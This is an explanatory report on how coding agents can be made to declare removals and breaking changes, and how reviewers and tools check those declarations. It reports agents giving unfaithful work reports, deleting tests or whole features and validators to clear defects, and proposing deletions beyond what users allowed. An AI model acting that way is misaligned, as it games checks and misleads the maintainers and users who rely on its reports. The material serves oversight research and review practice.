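Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain a removal and that, without a rule, agents declare half of them. The other 950 descriptions are silent, and 50 of those (5.3%) conceal a removal. Now suppose the project adopts the rule, with these results:

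| | Lists a removal | Writes "None" | Leaves the section out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pull requests with a removal | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 900 pull requests without one | 0 | 720 | 180 |

Of the 730 descriptions with "None", 10 (1.4%) are wrong, so "None" is considerably more reassuring than silence was. The 200 descriptions without the section are the riskiest group, since 10% of them have an undeclared removal, but the server can automatically send them all back. It couldn't do this if agents were allowed to omit the section when they had nothing to declare.

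The benefit disappears if agents write "None" out of habit. If the 950 agents that used to be silent all wrote it without checking, 5.3% of their answers would be wrong, as before. To prevent this, the rule requires the agent to go through its diff first. Even a careless "None" is more useful than silence to a reviewer who finds a deleted function, because the reviewer can point to a false statement.

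### Recording removals in commit trailers

A pull request description usually stays on the hosting site, while a commit message travels with the code. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes using commit messages to record the reasoning behind a change, so that later agents can look it up. Lore uses trailers, which are footers that version control software can search. These are among the ones it defines:

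| Trailer | What it records |
|---|---|
| `Constraint:` | A rule that shaped the decision |
| `Rejected:` | An alternative the author dismissed, and why |
| `Scope-risk:` | How much the change could affect: narrow, moderate or wide |
| `Reversibility:` | Whether it can be undone: clean, migration-needed or irreversible |
| `Directive:` | An instruction to whoever edits the code next |
| `Not-tested:` | What the author didn't check, and why |

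Lore has fields for some things that the entry format above leaves out. If an agent considered deprecating `export_xml` and decided against it, it can record that under `Rejected:`, and a reviewer can use `Not-tested:` to see where to look first.

However, Lore doesn't require agents to declare removals or breaking changes. It has no trailer for removals, and its opening line explains why the author made a change instead of what changed. An agent could delete `export_xml` under the opening line "Reduce upkeep of the export module", add `Scope-risk: wide`, and never name the function. Every trailer is also optional, so readers can't infer anything from a missing one. Stetsenko concedes that the format makes claims easier to audit but doesn't solve the problem of trust. The paper proposes a six-month trial with two teams but reports no results.

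Lore does let teams add trailers of their own, so a project could define one for removals and require it in every commit. A separate trailer for each field would be confusing in a commit with several removals, because it would be unclear which `Replacement:` belonged to which `Removed:`. Lore's `Rejected:` trailer avoids a similar problem by putting the alternative and the reason on one line, with a vertical bar between them. The same approach works for removals:

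```
chore(export)!: remove export_xml

BREAKING CHANGE: export_xml is gone; the library cannot write XML.

Removed: export_xml | not requested | no replacement
Removed: test for export_xml | not requested | no replacement
Rejected: deprecate it first | would add code to the module
```

The `BREAKING CHANGE:` line is still necessary because release tools scan for it. A commit that only moves the private helper function would end with `Removed: none`. A hook could reject any commit without a `Removed:` line.

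## How can a reviewer check that a declaration is complete?

A reviewer can check a declaration by comparing it with a second list of removals and breaking changes, made from the code alone without consulting the agent or the declaration. An agent that overlooked a deletion when writing the declaration may well overlook it again when asked to check, and a person who has read the declaration may look only for what it mentions.

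### Comparing the two lists

An item on both the agent's list and the list made from the code is a correctly declared change. An item only on the list made from the code is an undeclared change, and one only on the agent's list may be a phantom change, which the agent declared but didn't make. Completeness is the share of real changes that the agent declared, and accuracy is the share of the agent's claims that are true.

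The agent should declare four edits to the export module, (a) to (d). Suppose its description reads "Remove `export_xml` and `export_json`. `export_csv` now requires `encoding`", but `export_json` is still in the code. The reviewer uses one tool to compare the two versions' public interfaces and another to list deleted files.

| Change | Really in the code? | Declared? | Found by the tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
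| (a) `export_xml` deleted | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) `encoding` now required | yes | yes | yes |
| (c) default date format changed | yes | no | no |
| (d) test for `export_xml` deleted | yes | no | yes |
| `export_json` deleted | no | yes | no |

The agent declared two of the four real changes, so completeness is 2/4, or 50%. Two of its three claims are true, so accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. But the reviewer doesn't have the "really in the code" column and can only compare the declaration with the three changes the tools found. The agent declared two of those, so the reviewer measures completeness as 2/3, or 67%. This is higher than the true figure because the tools and the agent both missed the date format change.

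The size of the error depends on how well the tools find each kind of change. Let *C* be the true completeness, *d* the share of declared changes that the tools find, and *u* the share of undeclared changes that they find. The measured completeness *M* is:

*M* = *Cd* / (*Cd* + (1 − *C*)*u*)

In the example, *C* is 1/2, *d* is 1 and *u* is 1/2, so *M* is 2/3. If the tools found declared and undeclared changes equally well, *M* would equal *C*, however many changes they missed. In practice *u* is probably lower than *d*, because agents and tools both notice a deleted public function more easily than a changed default inside a function. If the tools found every declared change but only 60% of undeclared ones, a measured completeness of 80% would mean a true completeness of about 71%.

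Tools can also make an agent look worse than it is. If the interface tool mistook the moved helper, edit (e), for a deletion, the reviewer would measure 2/4, which is correct only by coincidence. If the agent had declared the new date format, that item would appear only on the agent's list and look like a phantom change. A reviewer should therefore look up each unmatched claim in the diff before calling it false.

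Kong and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that human developers had documented 95.4% of the breaking commits that old tests exposed. They also found that the tests exposed 2,206 (81%) of the 2,724 commits that developers had documented as breaking, so a list built from tests alone would have missed about a fifth of them. Nobody knows how many breaks both the tests and the developers missed, so the 95.4% is a measured completeness, like the 2/3 in the example, and the true figure may be lower.

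### Deleted files and changed interfaces

The reviewer should use the tools to compare the agent's code with the version of the main code from which the agent's branch split off. If someone has since added a feature to the main code, comparing with its latest version would make the agent appear to have deleted that feature. The tools' settings should also come from that older version, because a pull request can change which functions a tool ignores.

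#### Files

The simplest check lists the files that have gone. For the export module, the version control program Git might produce this:

```
git diff --name-status -M main...HEAD

M   src/export.py
A   src/export_helpers.py
D   tests/test_export_xml.py
```

With three dots, Git starts from the point where the branch split off. `M` means modified, `A` added and `D` deleted, so the last line shows edit (d). The `-M` option makes Git look for renamed files, each of which would otherwise appear as a deletion and an addition.

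Git detects renames by comparing file contents, and by default it treats two files as a rename if they are at least 50% similar. An agent could therefore move a file and drop a third of its contents, and the list would show only a rename. Git prints the similarity next to each rename, and a low figure is a reason to open the file. The list also can't show a deletion inside a file that remains. If the XML test had been in a file with other tests, Git would have reported its removal only as a modification to that file.

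#### Functions and parameters

Finding deletions inside files requires comparing syntax trees, as Ferdous and colleagues did for agents' pull requests. The comparison would find edits (a) and (b) in the example.

Source code alone can be misleading in Python, where a program can create a function or give it another name while it runs. AexPy therefore also loads the package and inspects the resulting objects. It can trace a public name to a function defined elsewhere.

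JavaScript is even harder to check because it has no type declarations. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* describes one tool that inferred the missing types and found only 14 of 176 breaking changes. Another tool, which forced code to run to learn its structure, found about 60%.

Rust programmers can use cargo-semver-checks, which applies a separate rule for each kind of break. According to the Rust project's goal for 2026, it has 245 of these rules but can't yet detect that a parameter's type has changed. If a function that took a number now takes text, every existing call fails and the tool reports nothing. Type changes are the largest class of breaks it still misses. Its largest source of false alarms is packages that republish parts of other packages.

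The tool's introductory page, *cargo semver checks*, says that every false alarm is a bug and that each report should point to a file and an approximate line. The location helps a reviewer quickly check for false alarms, which can still occur. Nowak and Gruevski scanned popular packages with the tool and confirmed 3,062 violations through automated and manual checks. Their scan doesn't measure how many violations the tool missed, because they examined only the ones it reported.

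For Java, japicmp and Revapi compare the compiled files of two versions. This is awkward for pull requests because someone has to compile both versions first, as *Roseau* (Latappy, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) explains. Earlier studies could automatically build only about half of the Java projects on GitHub. Compiling and packaging one version of Guava, a widely used Google library, took 69 seconds on average. The paper's own tool, also called Roseau, reads the source code directly and took about one second.

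Latappy and colleagues also give an example of a break that a human reviewer would easily miss. A library's public class extends an internal class, and the maintainers add a method to the internal class that its subclasses must implement. A user's program that extends the public class then fails to compile, although the maintainers deleted nothing and edited only internal code. When they ran Roseau on all 6,839 commits in Guava's history, they also found one that removed 270 methods from a single class. That commit rolled back earlier work, and Conventional Commits doesn't require anyone to mark the removals in a rollback.

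#### Web interfaces

Programs that communicate over the web often rely on a specification of the requests a service accepts. The tool oasdiff compares two versions of a specification in the common OpenAPI format, and buf does the same for Protocol Buffers, another format for describing data and services. These tools can find a deleted request type or a newly required field without reading the service's code.

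Tools that compare API specifications miss a removal if the agent deletes a feature from the code but leaves the specification unchanged. The code review service CodeRabbit, for example, runs oasdiff on changed specification files with names such as `openapi.yaml`, according to its *oasdiff* page, so in this case it would have nothing to compare. A project can avoid the problem by generating the specification from the code. AutoGuard, a research tool covered in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, does this for one Java framework, but it still misses changes to a response's structure when the status code stays the same.

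#### Changes inside a function

All of these comparisons can miss a change that leaves the interface as it was. Interface tools can often detect a new default if it is written in the function's parameter list, as in `date_format="%Y-%m-%d"`. If the code sets the format inside the function, as in the example, the parameter list stays the same.

This gap is large, since 68.1% of the breaks in the 1,519 documented breaking commits that Kong and colleagues classified changed behaviour rather than names or parameters. Some of these behavioural changes were also removals. For example, the maintainers of octokit/rest.js, a JavaScript library for working with GitHub, dropped support for logging in with details stored in a `netrc` file. They deleted `netrc` from a line of text listing the accepted login methods, along with the code branch that handled it. The function's name and parameters stayed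 the same.

### Running the old tests on the new code

Tests can reveal changes in behaviour because they run the program. An agent's own test run is weak evidence, however, since the agent may have edited or deleted the tests that would have failed. Kong and colleagues avoided this problem with a three-step procedure:

1. Run the old tests on the old code and confirm that they pass.
2. Keep the old tests, but replace the rest of the code with the new version.
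3. Run the tests again. Any new failure is a possible breaking change.

In the example, this restores the test that the agent deleted, and that test fails because `export_xml` no longer exists. A test that calls `export_csv` without an encoding also fails. The new date format causes a failure only if an old test checks the format of an exported date.

Old tests can miss even a plain deletion. The maintainers of socket.io, a library for live communication between browsers and servers, removed a method called `binary`, and the project's tests still passed. Several months later, a developer asked what to use instead. Other breaks appear only in unusual conditions. When octokit/rest.js dropped an option for following redirects, users could notice only if a server redirected their requests, and no test simulated a redirect.

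The 81% that Kong and colleagues measured may be too high an estimate for changes nobody has noticed, since developers are more likely to have tests for behaviour they know matters. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* cites a Java study in which researchers planted faults in libraries and ran the tests of programs that used them. The tests caught 47% of faults in libraries that the programs used directly and 35% of faults in libraries they used indirectly.

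#### Comparing outputs

A test usually checks only part of what a function does. Gilesi, the tool from *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots*, records every call to the library while the same tests run, including inputs, outputs and errors. It then compares the recordings from the old and new versions. For example, a test that exports a table containing a date but checks only the number of rows still passes after edit (c), but the recordings differ. Gilesi found 96% of planted changes in behaviour, compared with 89% for ordinary tests. It can't detect a change in a function that no test calls, or one that affects only what the program writes to a disk or network.

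Another approach needs no tests. *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning* (2022) introduced Sembid, which follows the chain of calls from each public function. Where code in that chain has changed, Sembid estimates how much the code's meaning differs and whether the difference can affect the public function's output. It found more than three times as many affected functions as unit tests did.

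A difference in output may be a fix rather than a break. The old date format might have been a bug, and no tool can determine from the code alone which format the maintainers wanted. Researchers call this the oracle problem. It is a serious obstacle for a tool that has to block bad releases, but it matters less to a reviewer checking a declaration, who only needs to know whether the agent mentioned the new format. The maintainers can then decide whether they want it.

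Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Any tool that automatically lists changes in behaviour will therefore miss some changes or report false ones for some programs.

#### Edited tests as a clue

Reviewers can also learn a lot from the tests that an agent edited. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* reports a study of 296 changes in library behaviour that broke existing uses. The developers had documented only 82 of them (27.7%), but 267 (90.2%) came with changes to the library's own tests. If an agent changes a test to expect `2026-12-05` instead of `05/12/2026`, a reviewer can spot edit (c) from that one line.

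A reviewer can quickly read the altered expectations in existing tests, which point to the kind of change that interface tools miss. An edited test doesn't always mean a breaking change, since people edit tests for many harmless reasons.

Together, the methods cover all four edits in the example, though some only if the right test exists:

| Method | (a) Deleted function | (b) Required parameter | (c) Date format | (d) Deleted test file |
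|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of deleted files | no | no | no | yes |
| Interface comparison | yes | yes | no | no |
| Old tests on new code | yes | if a test omits `encoding` | if a test checks a date | no |
| Comparison of recorded outputs | yes | if a test omits `encoding` | if a test exports a date | no |

A removal is hardest to find when it deletes an internal check that no test covers. If an agent deletes the lines that reject malformed input, the file and the interface remain, and tests with valid input give the same results. The reviewer has to find the deleted lines in the diff.

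### How accurate are the tools?

Several of these methods have published accuracy figures. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real changes it finds. The three Java results come from Latappy and colleagues, the old-test result from Kong and colleagues, and the figures for AexPy and Gilesi from *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*.

| Method | Precision | Recall | What recall was measured on |
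|---|---|---|---|
| AexPy | 93.5% | 86.9% | Known breaking changes in Python packages |
| japicmp | 90% | 82% | Benchmark of 267 constructed Java changes |
| Revapi | 85% | 97% | The same benchmark |
| Roseau | 98% | 99% | The same benchmark |
| Old tests on new code | not given | 81% | Documented breaking commits in JavaScript |
| Gilesi | not given | 96% | Planted changes in behaviour |
| Sembid | 81.3% | 90.3% | Changes in behaviour in minor and patch releases |

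When checking whether a declaration is complete, recall matters more than precision. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm by glancing at the diff, but a removal the tool misses makes the declaration look more complete than it is. This favours Revapi over japicmp, even though Revapi raises more false alarms.

Not all the figures in the table are comparable with each other. Each case in the Java benchmark contains one isolated change, whereas a real pull request may rename, move and edit the same function at once. Latappy and colleagues also refined the benchmark on which their own tool came first. Roseau's 99% recall covers only changes that stop a program from compiling or linking, so it doesn't measure whether the tool detects other changes, such as a different date format.

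Detection tools also improve over time. In an older test of Java tools, japicmp's detection rate was 65.58%, partly because it couldn't yet handle generics, which let the same code work with many types. Latappy and colleagues got their higher result with a newer version of japicmp and on a revised benchmark.

### Can a language model do the checking?

A language model can read both prose and code, so it is an obvious candidate for comparing a description with a diff. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied unfaithful work reports and then built FaithDetector, a checker based on GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector takes the agent's report and the record of the work that preceded it, compares each claim it can check with the record, and gives a verdict with the supporting evidence.

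The baseline was the same model with the same material and a plain request to find unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labelled:

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims: precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims: recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims: F1 | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| Faithful claims: F1 | 97.21% | 92.93% |
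| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The faithful claims were easier to classify and raise the average, so the macro-F1 of 93.06% somewhat overstates how well FaithDetector catches unfaithful ones. It missed about 13% of those, compared with 40% for the baseline. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from telling the model what kinds of error to look for or from making it go through the report claim by claim.

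In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector could also be too strict. When an agent claimed that an installation command had created a certain file, which the command normally does, FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

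These results concern claims that an agent made. In the export example, FaithDetector would probably catch the false statement that the agent removed `export_json`. The description makes no claim about the date format or the deleted test, so FaithDetector would have nothing to check for either. The 86.98% recall therefore doesn't measure the share of undeclared removals that FaithDetector would find.

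Requiring agents to write "None" when they have nothing to declare changes this somewhat, because it gives the checker a claim to compare with the diff. But to refute "None", the checker has to search the whole diff for a removal, which is harder than looking up one named function. Yang and colleagues didn't measure performance on such claims separately.

A model could instead read the diff without the description and list everything that users or testers have lost. A second step would then compare that list with the declaration. This might find deleted internal checks, which the other methods easily miss. The model's recall on removals would need measuring first, since the much older Gemini 2.0 had only limited success at recognising breaking commits in Raj and colleagues' test.

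Another practical obstacle is access to records. FaithDetector reads the log of the agent's work, which a company can keep for its own agents. But the maintainer of a public project who receives a stranger's pull request usually has only the description and the diff. Yang and colleagues recommend using the checks to support human review, not replace it.

### How carefully do people review agents' changes?

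Human reviewers have to judge what the tools flag and find what the tools miss. Several studies suggest that people are spending less effort on review, but their findings differ on whether coding agents are the cause.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total. They divided each person's reviews into an early and a late period, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over roughly the same months, approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell.

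Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals. They acknowledge that agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work. Approval rose more with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, which is evidence against the improvement explanation. But review count and date increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate.

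The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it appears. A reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say than one who wants it fixed, so comments should fall when approvals rise, even if reviewers read just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many comments as before.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) tracked 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects adopted agents. To separate the effect of agents from general trends, the study also tracked 228 developers in projects without any agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Awan concludes that wider changes in software development explain the decline better than agents do.

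The two studies conflict on speed, and Yu and colleagues found that reviews of agents' changes came later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9. That figure includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so it doesn't show that people read more slowly. Both studies found that reviewers approved more and wrote less, which is the finding that matters for declarations, but neither measured how many removals reviewers overlooked.

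Awan attributes only one large change to agents, a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. A longer description may include more declarations, but it takes longer to read, and a removal mentioned near the end is easy to miss. This is another reason to put removals under their own heading.

Records of who reviewed a change can also give a false impression of human oversight. Duma and colleagues found that, of the agent pull requests that received any review, AI tools alone reviewed 58.8%, people alone 10.1%, and both 31.1%. A person reviewed about 16% of all agent pull requests, counting those that received no review. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, however, a person reviewed almost the same share of agents' pull requests (30%) as of people's (31%). These figures predate the rise in human review that Agarwal and colleagues found by early 2026.

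People who commented on agent pull requests didn't always evaluate the code. Of their comments, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check. Duma and colleagues classed 65% as human review, but that category includes remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

Even careful reviewers find compatibility hard to judge. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* cites a study in which expert developers correctly answered only about 60% of questions about compatibility. Having a person read the whole diff and decide what might break is therefore an unreliable way to make the second list.

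It makes more sense for the server to run the file and interface comparisons and the old tests on every pull request, and show the reviewer only the items that don't match the declaration. In the export example, the reviewer would see two items, a deleted test that the agent didn't mention and a declared deletion of `export_json` that the tools couldn't find. The reviewer could settle both in a minute and spend the remaining time on edited tests and on lines deleted inside functions, where an undeclared date format change or a missing safety check is most likely to be.

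## What should happen when a removal was not declared?

Suppose a reviewer finds that an agent deleted `export_xml` without mentioning it in its declaration. The project has to decide what happens to the function and what to do about the incomplete report. It could block the merge until the agent restores the code, or return the finding to the agent, which must then restore the code or justify the removal. It could also accept a harmless removal but record a reporting failure, or ignore the omission and judge only the code.

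### The case for each policy

If the project blocks the merge until the removed code is restored, nobody loses anything while people discuss the removal. The Linux kernel's *Handling regressions* guide similarly tells developers always to consider reverting a change that breaks something for users, because this is often the quickest and least dangerous fix, and a corrected version can follow later. In January 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called this "revert and rethink". He thinks developers are sometimes too attached to their changes, and that a quick revert spares maintainers the stress of a pending complaint.

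Restoring code is easier still before a merge, when nobody uses the new version yet. But the kernel's rule covers breaks that people run into, and according to the guide, developers should not track theoretical ones found by automated tests. A tool can detect that `export_xml` is missing, but not whether anyone used it.

Some projects are stricter about disclosure. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), Rust accepts AI-generated changes only if the contributor discloses them and meets several other conditions, and reviewers may close a pull request that doesn't comply "no questions asked".

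Returning the finding to the agent makes sense because the agent may be able to resolve it in minutes, by restoring the function or pointing out where it went. The agent can also explain why it removed the code, and there is often a good reason. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, found that deleted lines made up a larger share of the fixes that maintainers merged than of those they rejected. The odds of acceptance rose by a factor of 1.3 for every additional ten percentage points of deleted lines. Always requiring restoration could also worsen the opposite problem, because *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) found that agents tend to keep code that developers would remove.

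A project can accept the removal and still record that the agent failed to declare it. Maintainers who are glad to lose an unused helper function shouldn't have to restore it because the description left it out. The omission is still worth recording, because an agent's habit of deleting tests without saying so becomes visible only over many pull requests. Projects often lose this kind of information. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 38.8% of the rejected pull requests had been closed without an explanation. The record helps only if someone uses it to revise the rules file or choose another agent.

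If reviewers judge only the code, the description can't mislead them. One reviewer quoted in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." This policy also avoids arguments about whether "clean up" counts as a declaration. But it works only if the reviewer reads the whole diff carefully, and it doesn't help people who read the description or the release notes instead.

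### Is an omission evidence about the rest of the change?

Supporters of these policies disagree partly because some see an undeclared removal as only a gap in the text, which the reviewer can fill, while others think it suggests that the agent lost track of its own work, so the reviewer should look for more. Which view is right depends on whether undeclared removals cluster in the same pull requests.

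A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 80% of runs an agent is careful and fails to declare 10% of its removals, while in the other 20% it is careless and fails to declare 60%. Before looking, a reviewer should expect the agent to have left out any given removal with a probability of:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

Now the reviewer finds an undeclared removal. The probability that this was a careless run rises from 20% to 60%, because careless runs produce 0.12 of the 0.20. The chance that the agent also failed to declare another removal in the same pull request is then:

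0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

Finding one omission has doubled the omission rate the reviewer should expect. If every run had the same 20% rate, the reviewer would learn nothing about the next run from finding an omission in this one.

The real degree of clustering is unknown, but there is some reason to expect it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents departed from their plans, their reports still tended to resemble the plans. A report could therefore omit several unplanned deletions from the same session.

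Many reviewers already judge pull requests by their descriptions. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 64.9% of respondents said they put off or skip AI-written pull requests with vague or generic AI-generated descriptions. This was the most common reason, ahead of very large changes and missing tests (51.0% each). These answers show how reviewers behave, but not whether their suspicion is justified. Gong and colleagues point out that acceptable code can come with a description that misstates its scope. A reviewer who finds an undeclared removal therefore has good reason to read the rest of the diff more closely, but little reason to reject it for the omission alone.

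### What does a false alarm cost?

The other disagreement is about how much harm unnecessary warnings do. A tool may mistake a moved helper function for a deleted one, or correctly report a deletion that the maintainers want. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 17,500 comments by the review service CodeRabbit that developers had rejected. In 23.7% of them, the tool objected to something the developer had chosen deliberately, and 10.0% were outside the aim of the pull request. These concerned code quality in general, but a deletion check could easily produce the same kinds of unwanted comments.

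Let *p* be the probability that a finding is a harmful removal, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose that a question to the agent takes five minutes of a reviewer's time and that restoring code unnecessarily wastes an hour. Suppose also that losing a public function would cost ten hours of repairs, and losing a private helper half an hour. The finding then has to be at least this likely to be a harmful removal:

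| What may be gone | To justify a question | To justify restoring the code |
|---|---|---|
| Public function | 0.8% | 9% |
| Private helper | 14% | 67% |

A reviewer should ask about even a doubtful finding if it concerns the public interface. The reviewer needs much stronger evidence before insisting that a private helper be restored.

The five-minute estimate holds only if the agent answers the question and does nothing else, which may be optimistic. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents with five models refactor small, clean programs, and repeated the request ten times. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Before first stopping, they rewrote up to 31 times as much code as they had started with, and some resumed editing after declaring the work finished. They also deleted things they had added and sometimes added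 them again.

Jiang and colleagues designed their simulated user to be unreasonably persistent, and it never named anything to change. A finding about `export_xml` is far more specific, so it would probably cause fewer needless edits. A project can limit the risk by letting the agent reply without changing the code, and by comparing the code with the old version again if the agent does edit it.

### An experiment with a deletion check

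*Fixed or Deleted?* comes closest to testing what happens when a project sends a deletion back to the agent. Its author, Laura Wynter, is affiliated with the company that develops and sells CodeAssure, the checker used in the experiment. To reduce the risk of bias, Wynter's team wrote the defects and their scoring specifications before any agent ran, and published the outcome of every run.

The experiment used 25 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects and breaking at least one of the project's rules. In one, code that handled data imported code that handled web pages, which the project didn't allow. The pull requests contained 31 planted defects in total. Three Claude models of different sizes worked on every pull request five times in each of three configurations, for a total of 125 runs per model and configuration.

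In the first configuration, the agent worked alone and had to review the pull request and fix any problems. In the other two, the checker reported where each violation was and what the repair should achieve. If findings remained after the first attempt, the agent got another session. These two configurations differed only in whether the checker's deletion check was on. That check alerted the agent if a file that the pull request had added was now gone.

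Wynter counted a feature as removed if the defects had disappeared but so had the code in at least one of these added files, leaving tests aside. For the two pull requests whose feature was a rename, undoing the rename also counted. The table shows the number of such runs out of 125:

| Model | Alone | Checker, deletion check off | Checker, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
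| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Deleting a feature is the quickest way to eliminate its defects, and the largest model did this most often when it worked alone. Precise information about the defects greatly reduced removals for Fable but barely reduced them for Sonnet, and Haiku removed features more often when it had that information. Treating the deletion as a problem reduced removals for all three models.

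The deletion check raised the average cost of a change by 13% to 42%. For Fable, it went from $1.22 to $1.73. The number of runs that needed a second session rose from 33 to 41 for Haiku, from 19 to 46 for Sonnet and from 7 to 18 for Fable. But the share of runs that ended with a repair that compiled and kept the feature also rose, from 54% to 69% for Haiku, from 70% to 90% for Sonnet and from 85% to 93% for Fable. The improvement for Fable could be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). Fable kept files that it would otherwise have deleted, but nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile, and the agents had no compiler to test them with.

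Nine runs still ended in a removal even though the deletion check was on. In six, the checker reported the deletion, but the agent didn't restore the feature before its session ended. In two, the checker failed to report the deletion. In the last, the agent emptied the file instead of deleting it, which the check didn't cover. The first six runs are a reason to keep the merge blocked while the agent responds, since it may not act on the report.

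The check also looked only at whole files. Wynter inspected 851 apparent repairs from all the workflows, including a comparison with GitHub's own AI reviewer, and found 21 Python repairs that kept the file but removed the behaviour. In these cases, the planted defect was a forbidden import that a validator needed. The agent satisfied the import rule by deleting the validator, and no other code did the validation. Eight of these removals happened with the deletion check on. Wynter recommends extending the check to functions and validators.

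When an agent repairs an existing pull request, projects that copy this check should compare its work with the pull request as it stood before the repair. The agents deleted files that the pull request had introduced. Those files did not exist when the branch split off from the main code, so a comparison with that point would show no deletion.

The paper doesn't report what the agents disclosed. Wynter scored the final commits, so an agent that announced it had removed a feature counted the same as one that called the removal a fix. The transcripts could show what the agents disclosed, but they are available only under a confidentiality agreement. The results therefore support checking for deletions and sending them back to the agent. They don't show whether declared removals are safer than undeclared ones, or how well agents would justify a removal if the project let them.

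### When the agent adds the declaration late

If the server rejects the export pull request for not mentioning `export_xml`, the agent can add "Removes `export_xml`" to the description and resubmit it. The pull request then passes the check with the function still removed. Unless someone has to decide whether to allow the removal before the agent resubmits, the check only ensures that the description mentions it.

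Stream's *Keeping public API in check with the Kotlin binary validator plugin* describes a similar arrangement. The plugin compares a program's public interface with a saved list and fails if the two differ. When it fails during a commit, Stream's commit hook updates the list to match the new code. The updated list becomes part of the pull request, where a reviewer can quickly see that a function has been removed. But the hook has already cleared the failure by then, so the protection depends on the reviewer.

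A late declaration is as informative as an early one to a reader who hasn't opened the diff, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent examined its work, because the agent may only have copied a tool's finding. In the export example, the tools missed the new date format, so an agent that copied all their findings would still leave it out, and the declaration would now look complete.

*Fixed or Deleted?* describes a pull request that added a required parameter to a function and left four calls without it. The checker reported only one of those calls. In four of five runs with the checker, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, whereas it repaired the whole defect in all five runs without the checker. A message about an incomplete declaration should therefore tell the agent to go through the whole diff again, not just add the missing item.

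It also helps to treat the missing declaration and the removal as separate problems. A late declaration can correct the description, but someone other than the agent should decide whether the function may be removed. Node.js' *Collaborator Guide* has a precedent in its rules for unintended breaking changes. Normally, at least two voting members of the project's technical steering committee must approve a breaking change to the main branch. If one is merged by accident, a collaborator can revert it, or the committee, which had the authority to refuse the change, can label it as breaking "after-the-fact". Either way, the documentation and changelog have to describe the break.

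When a named person accepts the removal, later readers also know whom to ask about it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.7% of responses raised the lack of an accountable author who could explain or maintain AI-written code.

The project should keep a record of the agent's first declaration. If the agent declared two of four changes at first and the other two after a rejection, the first declaration was 50% complete. Counting only the corrected declaration would make almost every agent appear to have declared everything.

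### Matching removals to the original request

One stricter remedy is to match every declared removal to the user's original request and undo any that the request doesn't cover. The check uses the request because the agent can't rewrite it, as it could its own description. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* found four documents that treat the original prompt as an input to review, which would make this check possible.

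Requests seldom state their limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies permission checkers, which are models that decide whether to allow an agent's proposed action. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Across 128 such tasks, the checkers of three coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed. Of those 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

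Matching `export_xml` to "simplify the export module" would have the same problem. A checker would have to guess, and a stronger model might not guess better. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models didn't consistently reduce wrong approvals, because the necessary information was missing.

Stating the limits helped much more. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules in place, none proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs. For the export module, a user could write "simplify the export module, but keep every public function, file format and default". This might prevent the removal, which is better than catching it.

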